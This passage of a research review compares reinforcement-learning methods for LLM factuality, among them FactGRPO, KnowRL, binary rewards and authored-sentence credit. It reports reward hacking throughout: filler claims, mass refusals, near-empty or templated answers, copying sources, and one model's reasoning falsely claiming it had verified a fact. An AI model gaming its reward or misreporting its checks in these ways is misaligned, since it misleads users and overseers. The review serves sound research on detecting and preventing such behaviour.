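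Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8 per cent, but a win rate of only 37.8 per cent. They had chosen the pairs for precision without judging relevance, so it is fairer to compare DPO with the precision-only reward, which did somewhat better on every measure.

Of the six question sets, Factory-Hard had the largest gain in precision and the lowest win rate. It consists of human-checked questions that even leading models answer poorly. Precision rose from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 47.1 per cent of the time, the only win rate below half. Adding filler to the answers would produce this pattern, but these figures are not enough to tell whether that happened.

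One pair of answers in the paper shows both a real improvement and some padding. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model gave the wrong founder, made up a number of annual emergency visits and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left all of this out and gave the correct address. But it repeated the address and the founding date, and it included remarks such as that the hospital had "undergone significant transformations". In its reasoning, which the reward does not cover, it wrote that it had verified the address before, although it had no search tool.

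Llama models supplied the reward, while the original VeriScore models and GPT-4o did the final scoring, so the policy probably did not just learn one grader's quirks. However, both versions of VeriScore credit any supported claim, whatever it is about. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Five methods on one base model

The researchers who did the rerun call Meta's method FactGRPO. They first tried to reproduce each of the five methods in its original setting. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Meta had used, with each method and compared the results with the original model.

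*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of its own answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the larger share of supported facts. It avoids better-informed answers from elsewhere because of a pilot study, in which training a small Llama model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents raised its errors from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. A likely reason is that the model learned to state the kind of detail it didn't know.

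Huang and Chen's method, FactAlign, labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad. A good answer must score above 0.75 on F1@100, which combines precision with progress towards a target of 100 claims. Like FLAME, FactAlign trains on answers scored in advance, but it collects new ones between rounds. The policy therefore has fewer chances to learn which errors the grader misses.

The other two methods were designed around short questions with known answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus extra reward for supported facts in the reasoning and for correct formatting. *FAITH* (2026), which is unrelated to the two FaithRL methods, estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt and trains with a reward that depends on the estimate.

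The table shows the rerun's results on 490 biographies. The last two columns give credit only to supported claims that a language model also judged relevant to the request. F1 here combines precision with progress towards a target of 20 supported claims.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
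| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's across these biographies, a set of general factual requests called Alpaca-Fact, and two sets of short questions. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, in biographies that were typically a few words long. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1, which stopped being significant when the researchers raised the target from 20 claims to 23.

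The methods looked somewhat better in their own settings. In the rerun, FLAME improved the factual score of biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, compared with the published 5.6. Its answers won 37.7 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, against a published 51.2, although the researchers had to use substitutes for reward models that were not released and a judge model that had been retired. FactAlign's released model made 19 per cent fewer unsupported claims than its starting point and 6 per cent more supported ones. A version retrained without the original recipe's general-purpose data got worse.

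### True claims about something else

In the rerun, "filler" means a claim that is supported but does not address the request. One policy trained on FactGRPO's reward, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three well-known ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. The same policy answered a request about a humorist called Shaolin with an account of the Shaolin Temple, which earned 0.84, and a request about Rangi Te Kanawa with a biography of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which earned 0.67.

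These answers came from a first run that left out the relevance term. The relevance judge rejected all three, but including the term would have made little difference because a rejection lowers the reward by at most 0.1.

Suppose the policy had stopped after stating that it had no information about Suarez. With no checkable claims, the precision term would be zero, and even a favourable relevance verdict would raise the total to only 0.1. A mostly invented biography with three supported claims out of 20 would score 0.14. The reward therefore ranks the honest answer below the invented one, and both far below the lecture on garden design.

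The researchers repeated the training with the relevance term included. The judge preferred the policy's answers about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. Scores on long answers changed by less than two points.

Filler appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* presents this as reward hacking, but among the methods that wrote full answers, the share of the 490 biographies containing filler ranged from 36 to 46 per cent, with FactGRPO at the bottom. Discounting irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4.1 points and the untrained model's by 6.8. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points against 12.7. The model evidently writes filler even without being rewarded for it, so although the reward favours filler, the rerun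 does not show that training made it more common.

A run this short could hardly have shown reward hacking. Over 400 training steps, FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches fluctuated by as much as 0.9. The policy hadn't learned to raise its reward, by hacking or otherwise. Meta's own ablation is better evidence of hacking, because there the reward had time to affect the policy and the win rate fell.

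### Refusals and very short answers

The main part of KnowRL's reward is 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the policy has probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is 3p − 1, which exceeds the reward for refusing only when p is above two-thirds.

Ren and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters before and after training, using 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 per cent, refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 per cent, and correct answers stayed at 1.7 per cent. Refusing more often is an improvement for a model that knows so few of the answers, but the training did not help it answer more questions correctly.

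In four of the rerun's five runs, the policy was refusing about 97 per cent of questions or more by the last fifth of training. The other run, which combined KnowRL's supervised stage with the paper's lower learning rate, refused only 0.2 per cent. The model that KnowRL's developers released refused 93 per cent of 500 SimpleQA questions and answered two correctly, down from nine for its starting point. Its score still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent because the score leaves out refusals.

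FAITH's answers became short instead. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. An answer that short can't mix an invented claim with true ones, but it is useless as a biography. The answers became short before reinforcement learning began, in a supervised stage that trained the model on short reference answers from question-answering datasets. The reward did nothing to reverse this, because it accepted any answer contained in the reference answer.

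Other changes that look like effects of the rewards also began in the supervised stages. KnowRL's biographies were longer and less precise than the untrained model's, but precision had already fallen to 27.0 per cent before reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 23.1 per cent, compared with 41.6 for the untrained model, but it was already down to 23.6 after the supervised stage. On long answers, reinforcement learning changed precision and F1 by less than three points for every method. In the common comparison, the rewards had little influence on what the models wrote, though the rerun's conclusion that they favour length, refusal or brevity may well be right.

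To test the rewards more directly, the researchers scored the models' answers with each method's reward. FLAME's reward, adjusted for length, gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers higher scores than the others, but only because the others lacked the required format and automatically received −1.

### How much the rerun settles

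The rerun tested Meta's method less fully than the others. It trained for 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and updated only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The researchers say that their result reflects a tenth of the training budget and does not settle how well the method works. They also trained each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

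Scores from the two papers are not directly comparable either. The untrained Llama model had a precision of 25.9 per cent on biographies in Meta's evaluation and about 35 per cent in the rerun. That gap of about 9 points is nearly half of the 21-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported for biographies.

*Only Say What You Know*, by a third team (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), provides some independent evidence. It used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for its own method. The average F1 score rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by less than a point for two smaller Qwen models. Llama's gain may partly reflect an extra stage that trained it to reason before answering. An all-or-nothing reward gave similar results. The F1 score doesn't measure relevance, so filler could also have raised it.

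Together, Meta's experiment and the rerun support the fairly narrow conclusion that, with enough training, a reward of this kind reduces the number of unsupported claims as well as their share. The reward also increases for true statements that don't answer the question. The relevance verdict offsets this on typical questions, but a weight of 0.1 is too small when the policy can supply almost no correct facts about the subject. Neither paper counted the irrelevant claims in the fully trained model's answers, so how much filler contributed to Meta's 23-point gain is unknown.

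The researchers who did the rerun suggest investigating rewards that credit only relevant, supported claims. Such a reward would give almost no credit to the answer about garden designers. It would also give none to an honest admission of ignorance, so whoever designs the reward would still need to add some credit for refusing when the policy doesn't know.

### When a true claim counts as unsupported

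Two of the researchers also tested VeriScore by labelling 300 claims from the rerun by hand. They could see the search results but not VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on only 78 per cent of the claims, so the task is hard even for people. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted and 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

These figures give rough estimates of the error rates m and f from the first section. VeriScore accepted about 43 per cent of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's figures apply to those claims, VeriScore missed about 3 per cent of the unsupported ones (m) and wrongly flagged about 32 per cent of the supported ones (f). Then 1 − m − f would be about 0.65, so a share penalty would keep roughly two-thirds of its strength if the errors were random.

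VeriScore's errors follow a pattern. Song and colleagues compared claims that it had accepted and rejected. The accepted ones read like encyclopaedia entries and closely matched a search result. The rejected ones often connected two things that no single result mentioned together, such as the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Training against this grader therefore favours well-documented generalities over specific or analytical statements, even when both are true. Filler tends to be well documented, so the grader's errors push the policy towards it, as the reward gap does.

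The audit suggests that filler was also rarer than the automatic labels indicate. The model that judged relevance was correct for 99 per cent of the claims it kept, but for only 55 per cent of those it marked as irrelevant.

The choice of source affected the scores more than the training method did. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1 to 14.0 per cent, and FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web evidence had supported. A web search finds more evidence than a single article contains, but it also misses the evidence for some true claims.

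## Failing the whole answer for one contradiction

When a reward counts supported claims, a policy can raise its score by adding safe claims, and it loses reward for true claims that a search fails to confirm. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid both problems by grading the answer as a whole instead of counting claims. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a grader finds no errors in the answer and 0 if it finds any.

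### What counts as an error

Before training, the researchers searched Google for each prompt and saved up to ten web pages, dropping prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the policy's answer. The grader, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole answer at once. Not splitting the answer into claims made training two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

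The paper is inconsistent about what the grader checks. In one place it says that an answer is correct if the evidence supports everything in it. But the formula and the grader's instructions give 1 to any answer that the evidence doesn't contradict, even if the answer contains information missing from the evidence. The method therefore penalises contradicted claims, but not claims that merely lack support. The abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026, also titled *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, mentions only contradictions.

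This rule lets many unsupported claims through. When people checked 320 claims for VeriScore, 144 lacked support, but the search results contradicted only nine of them. The stricter rule, though, would be almost unusable on whole answers. The audit of VeriScore suggested that it wrongly rejects about 32 per cent of supported claims. If one rejection failed the whole answer and the errors were independent, an entirely true answer with 20 claims would pass about once in 2,200 attempts. The lenient rule also does less harm when the search fails. If the passages are irrelevant, every answer passes and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whereas the stricter rule would teach it to avoid true claims.

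### The case for a coarse reward

Chen and colleagues argue that a policy exploits partial credit. If a slightly vaguer or more padded answer scores slightly higher, training reinforces vagueness and padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes padding that dilutes false claims when the penalty depends on the share of claims that are false. A binary reward doesn't rise with such changes unless they turn a failing answer into a passing one.

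Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of the argument in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They asked two reward models to score correct and incorrect answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles there that year. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win one, −18.8. With scores like these, GRPO would produce large advantages even in a group of only correct answers, based on differences that don't matter.

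Their analysis assumes that answers fall into a few levels of true quality, and that

reward = s · quality + constant + noise

where the noise is always smaller than s/2. Such a reward never ranks a worse answer above a better one, but it almost always separates answers that are equally good. Rounding the reward to the right levels removes the second fault without bringing back the first. In their experiments on following instructions and mathematics, training on rounded rewards was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores, and was often much better.

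This argument depends heavily on the assumption about noise. A grader that regularly misses errors in confident prose, whether it gives a score or a verdict, will reward confident prose. Viswanathan and colleagues also did not test factuality.

Chen and colleagues tried three variants, which show that a coarse reward isn't enough on its own. The first gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Although this reward was binary, the answers still got worse. A policy can pass the threshold by diluting unsupported claims with true filler. For example, an answer with two supported claims out of five fails, but adding two true filler claims makes it four out of seven, which passes. The second variant used the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the policy responded with correct but less relevant statements. In the third, the same grader rated the whole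 answer from 0 to 10, and the policy learned which styles scored higher. Failing the whole answer for one error prevents dilution because adding true sentences doesn't remove the error.

Like any strict gate, the rule slows learning early in training, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt fails. *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a model to verify facts, describes this problem for any output with several parts that must all be right. With eight attempts per prompt, as in this experiment, and twenty claims per answer, all eight attempts fail 3 per cent of the time if each claim passes with probability 0.95, but 91 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.8. Letting unsupported claims pass makes it less likely that all eight attempts fail.

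### Five claims or twenty

If each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right and the grader catches every mistake, an answer with five claims passes about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), and one with twenty about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). An answer with no claims always passes. The reward gives no credit for making claims, so used alone, it favours short answers, and refusals most of all.

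Some of a policy's claims are more doubtful than others. Suppose 15 of the twenty claims each have a 0.99 probability of passing and the other five 0.83, which keeps the average at 0.95. The full answer then passes 34 per cent of the time. Dropping the five doubtful claims would raise that to 86 per cent, while dropping five of the safe ones would raise it only to 36. The reward therefore gives the policy a much stronger incentive to leave out doubtful claims than safe ones.

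The KL penalty has to counter the weak push. As in Google's summary experiment, the ideal policy reweights the starting model's answers, here by a factor of exp(reward/β). All error-free answers have a reward of 1, so they get the same factor and their relative odds don't change. The ICML version of the paper reports this theoretical result. When β is small, the ideal policy is the starting model with its failing answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward alone does not favour this policy, because every policy that writes only passing answers scores 1, including one that always says "I don't know".

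Even perfect filtering shortens answers. If the starting model writes five-claim and twenty-claim answers equally often, the filtered model writes the five-claim kind 68 per cent of the time, and the average length falls from 12.5 claims to 9.7.

Grader errors can increase the advantage of near-empty answers. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 2 per cent of good, full answers but never fails a near-empty one, which the starting model writes once in a million times. Full answers then earn an average reward of 0.98, and the near-empty answer earns 1. At β = 0.001, this difference multiplies the odds of the near-empty answer by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the trained model almost always writes it. At β = 0.003, the factor is about 800, and the near-empty answer stays rare.

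In an ablation with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The ablation was probably on the four-billion-parameter model, since the main run of the larger model used 0.001 without trouble. The result shows that models can cheat this reward with vaguer or shorter answers if the KL penalty is too weak, although the lay summary of the ICML version says they cannot.

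### What the policies learned

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with eight and four billion parameters on real user prompts that called for facts. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on its most factual answers, applied DPO to pairs of better and worse answers, and ran reinforcement learning with two other rewards, a general quality score and VeriScore. The table gives the results for the larger model. The first two columns show the share of claims that the evidence did not support, in biographies and in answers about other, often obscure, subjects (WildHallucinations). PopQA and GPQA questions have short answers, and the models could reply "I don't know".

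| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA, wrong | GPQA, wrong | AlpacaEval | Ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality score | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
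| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward cut the rate on long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, averaged over two sets. On short answers, it cut wrong answers from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent, also averaged over two sets. For the smaller model, the figures fell from 66.2 to 37.7 per cent on long answers and from 68.7 to 41.9 per cent on short ones.

The fall in the long-answer rate is more surprising than it looks, because the rate counts every unsupported claim, while the reward penalised only contradicted ones. The rate would have stayed high if the policy had learned to invent claims that no web page would contradict. Perhaps the policy could not predict which inventions the saved pages would contradict, so it dropped doubtful claims whether or not the pages contradicted them. The measurement used GPT-4.1 models, not the training grader.

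Biographies did get much shorter, from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left about four supported ones. The policy evidently responded to the strong push against doubtful claims and mostly not to the weak one. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, answers also got shorter, but the raw win rate stayed at 59 per cent.

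Among the skill tests, the binary reward and VeriScore differ most on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues found that this policy wrote in broad generalities. Their description of that baseline doesn't mention the relevance verdict that restored the win rate in Meta's experiment, so the comparison may be unfair to continuous rewards. The gap was smaller for the four-billion-parameter model, which scored 38.4 with VeriScore, 43.0 with the binary reward and 41.7 before training.

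Reasoning and coding scores changed little under any method. This is partly because the researchers stopped a run if any skill score fell by more than 10 per cent on the same tests reported in the table. Still, runs with the binary reward typically lasted 2,000 steps, while the VeriScore runs caused larger losses in 1,000.

### Refusals

A refusal earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so a policy that only maximised reward would refuse every question. The trained model refused 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA questions. Before training, the model refused about 8 and 1 per cent respectively, judging by its error rates.

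Most of the new refusals replaced mistakes. On PopQA, refusals rose by about 47 points, while wrong answers fell by 44 and correct ones by only 2 or 3. Refusing at random would have lowered correct answers by about ten points. The result on GPQA's science questions was less clear, with wrong answers falling by 22 points and correct ones by nearly 5. When told to give its best guess, the model was right as often as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

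This is a much better outcome than KnowRL's, where four of the five rerun policies refused almost everything, even though KnowRL rewards a refusal less than a correct answer. The binary reward gives the two the same reward. Policies trained with it kept answering because the starting model answered, and the KL penalty and early stopping kept them close to that model.

### A second team's results

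The October 2026 rerun in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* did not cover this method, but Luo and colleagues trained five models with it as a baseline. Their results are far weaker than those Chen and colleagues reported. For Qwen3-8B, average precision rose from 60.2 to 62.7 per cent, and coverage, measured as progress towards a target number of supported claims, fell from 79.4 to 76.2. One set of hard questions, Factory, contributed most to both changes. Precision on biographies fell from 30.7 to 29.6 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported a gain of 30 points for the same model.

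Precision rose by about a point for Qwen3-14B and barely changed for Qwen3-4B, and coverage changed by less than two points for both. For the two Llama models, coverage rose by more than 11 points while precision fell slightly, though the extra stage that taught them to reason may explain some of that. Neither the large drop in unsupported claims nor the shortening appears in these results, though the Qwen policies may have changed too little for either to appear. Until someone repeats the original training in full, the evidence for the 30-point gain comes from one team.

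### Paying for coverage

Because the binary reward gives no credit for detail, a designer may want to add a term that does. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) gives half of its reward for making at least as many claims as the untrained model did. This prevents brevity, but it counts filler towards the total and would have penalised the shorter biographies above, which lost almost nothing except unsupported claims.

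A method from Baidu, described in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, rewards particular facts instead. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. A program splits the answers into claims, checks them against Wikipedia, and keeps the supported ones. After removing duplicates and unimportant items, it has a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The factual part of the reward is

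¼ · coverage + ¼ · checklist precision + ½ · truthfulness

Coverage is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the share of the items the answer either states or contradicts that it states correctly. A small grader with no evidence rates the truthfulness of every claim in the answer, and the program averages the ratings. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise bad formatting and answers over 850 tokens.

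If an answer states six of ten items correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its coverage is 0.6 and its checklist precision 0.86. With a truthfulness rating of 0.8, it earns 0.76. One safe claim from the list would earn up to 0.78, so a very short answer can still score higher than a flawed long one. But each further correct item adds 0.025, whereas under the binary reward it would add only risk. A complete, correct answer earns 1, and a refusal, which makes no claims, earns 0.

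The ablation on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters shows the effect of each part. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and its coverage column measures progress towards 32 supported claims.

| Reward | Biographies, supported | LongWiki precision | LongWiki coverage | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist terms only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
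| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| All three | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the best precision but nearly halved coverage, while using the checklist alone kept coverage but let errors through. Combining the two kept coverage and improved precision, though by less than truthfulness alone. Responses grew from about 100 to about 700 tokens, whereas they shrank under the binary reward. The win rates need some discounting because the opponent was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and the judge's criteria included comprehensiveness. Starting from an instruction-tuned model of the same size, the full method raised support in biographies by a smaller 3.9 points, to 65.0 per cent, and LongFact coverage from 41 to 69 per cent.

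Like the binary grader, the truthfulness grader has a blind spot for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. The researchers trained it only on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, leaving out those with too little evidence, which outnumbered the refuted claims by more than four to one. The checklist can't make up for this, because it rewards only facts that the base model had already produced and Wikipedia had confirmed. The score for an invented detail about an obscure person therefore depends entirely on how plausible it looks to the grader.

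## Answers that copy their sources

The policies in the last two sections answered from memory, and the grader looked for evidence afterwards. In retrieval-augmented generation, the policy reads the evidence before it writes, so it can easily avoid unsupported claims by repeating the passages word for word.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* is the most direct test of shifted hacking in this field. The researchers trained the same model on the same questions with the same grader, adding one defence at a time. After each addition, they measured how much the policy copied, how long and how empty its answers were, and how often it refused.

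### Why copying raises the reward

The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the grader, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, found supported by the passages. There was no separate main reward. The researchers sorted sentences into kinds:

- A sentence is copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages. Any other sentence is authored.
- An authored sentence is vacuous if the grader still accepts it when the question takes the place of the passages. "The song was released", in reply to a question about a song, needs no evidence at all.
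- An authored sentence is grounded if it is not vacuous and the passages support it.

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Suppose the grader accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The reward is then

R = ρ · s_c + (1 − ρ) · s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than sentences the policy writes itself, s_c − s_a is positive and the reward rises linearly with ρ. In an answer of n sentences, replacing one of the policy's own sentences with a copied one adds (s_c − s_a)/n to the reward on average, even though the policy's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

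On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need several-sentence answers, the grader rejected 15.3 per cent of the sentences that the untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2 per cent of those it copied from its sources. An answer with nothing copied would therefore score about 0.85 on average, and a fully copied answer about 0.96. Replacing one of the model's own sentences with a copied one would add about 0.03 to the score of a four-sentence answer, a small gain that GRPO's normalisation can magnify.

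Most of this gap in reward arises because the grader is largely right. People who marked the unsupported parts of 131,087 sentences in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers, found errors in 12.2 per cent of authored sentences and 1.9 per cent of copied ones. The reward also favours closeness to the source below the five-word threshold. Among authored sentences, the grader accepted 75 per cent of the least similar third to the passages and 91 per cent of the most similar third.

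### One exploit for another

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA after training. The vacuous column gives vacuous sentences as a share of the authored sentences that passed the support check, and the last column gives the share of ASQA's reference answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
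| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum, but the answers got much worse. They became shorter within the first quarter of training, and by the end 81 per cent contained no sentence the model had written itself.

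Llama-3.1-8B, trained in the same way, hardly copied its sources. It settled on a template instead, most often writing "A film was made." and "A song was released." These answers earned a reward of 99.8 but contained only 0.5 per cent of the reference answers. A team that tested only Qwen would have guarded against copying without discovering this problem.

The KL penalty kept copying at its old level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. The penalty did little to prevent these changes because the starting model already tended to respond in these ways. With the penalty's strength set to β = 0.04, the ideal policy raises the odds of an answer scoring 1.0 about twelvefold relative to one scoring 0.9, regardless of why the first answer scores higher. A larger β would reduce both the exploit and the improvement.

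The copy penalty subtracted λ times the share of copied words from the reward. The researchers set λ to 0.071, the gap between s_c and s_a on the training questions, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8 per cent, but the policy declined almost two-thirds of the questions. Refusals contain no copied words, so they avoided the penalty, and the grader must have accepted most of them, since the average reward was still 92. Declining therefore earned close to the full reward, while any answer in the policy's own words risked including an unsupported sentence.

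Across all models and question sets, 47 per cent of the copy-penalty policies' 3,821 refusals were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. One question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, California does not tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. Both the policy with only the KL penalty and the one with the copy penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

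The two DPO rows show that copying is easy to encourage. In the second row, the policy learned to copy more even though the two answers in each pair differed by at most two percentage points in how much they copied.

### Judging each sentence separately

GRPO also has a weakness here because it gives the whole answer a single advantage. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a question from the experiment, "What is Linux, what does it do, & why is it so popular?" The sentences below are made up. The passages are real, and they describe Linux as a popular operating system for web hosting and don't mention Linus Torvalds.

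| Answer | Sentence | Kind | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linux has become very popular over the last several years. | Copied | +1 | −1 |
| A | Linux is popular. | Vacuous | +1 | −1 |
| A | Few people use it at home, but it is the usual choice for web hosting. | Grounded | +1 | +1 |
| B | It starts before any other software and then manages the machine's resources. | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
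| B | Web hosts value its speed and security. | Grounded | −1 | +1 |
| B | Linus Torvalds released it in 1991. | Unsupported | −1 | −1 |

Answer A scores 1 because the passages support all three of its sentences, and answer B scores 0.67 because they support two of its three. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied and uninformative sentences in A and discourages the two supported sentences in B.

GRPO would have raised the probability of 75.5 per cent of the grounded sentences, 72.0 per cent of the copied ones, 58.8 per cent of the vacuous ones and only 20.7 per cent of the unsupported ones. These figures come from real samples from the untrained models and cover only sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed. The signal therefore discourages unsupported sentences but barely separates grounded sentences from copied ones.

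The proposed remedy, authored-sentence credit (ASC), produces the last column of the table. Each sentence has to pass three tests, and its credit is their product:

credit = [not copied] · [not vacuous] · max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

The first two factors are each 1 or 0. The third depends on p, the grader's probability that the passages support the sentence. It is 0 up to p = 0.5, then rises to 0.49 at p = 0.7, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1.

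The training program then standardises each sentence's credit, using the mean and standard deviation of the credits of all the sentences in the group, across answers. In the example, if p is 0.9 for every grounded sentence, three sentences have a credit of 0.85 and three have 0. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.425, so the first three sentences get an advantage of +1 and the other three get −1. Each token gets the advantage of its sentence.

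A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest possible credit, so training never reinforces it, and discourages it whenever another sentence in the group gets more credit. Refusals usually fail too, because the grader finds them either vacuous or unsupported. ASC also removes the incentive to leave sentences out. Deleting the Torvalds sentence would raise answer B's score from 0.67 to 1 under GRPO, whereas under ASC it would lower the advantage of B's other two sentences from 1 to 0.82, because the group's mean credit would rise.

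### What the policies wrote under this credit

The researchers trained four Qwen and Llama models, with three to nine billion parameters, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on those two datasets and three it had not trained on, for 20 settings in all. A held-out grader, Gemma-4-31B, judged the authored sentences. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five datasets. "Sentence reward" standardises sentences as ASC does but gives 1 for any supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones.

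| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| The same, with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

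Across the 20 settings, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38 per cent and raised the number of supported authored sentences, as counted by another held-out grader, by a median of 46 per cent. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 settings and did not rise significantly in any.

The other methods cut the error rate nearly as much, by 31 to 36 per cent at the median, and the sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that ASC had the lowest rate in 18 settings, but only after excluding every policy whose copying, vacuous sentences or refusals had risen by more than 3 points, or whose answers had become more than 15 per cent shorter. If the limit is 10 points instead of 3, ASC has the lowest rate in eight. ASC's real advantage is the number of supported authored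 sentences it produces. In 19 of the 20 settings, no other method matched that number while making fewer errors.

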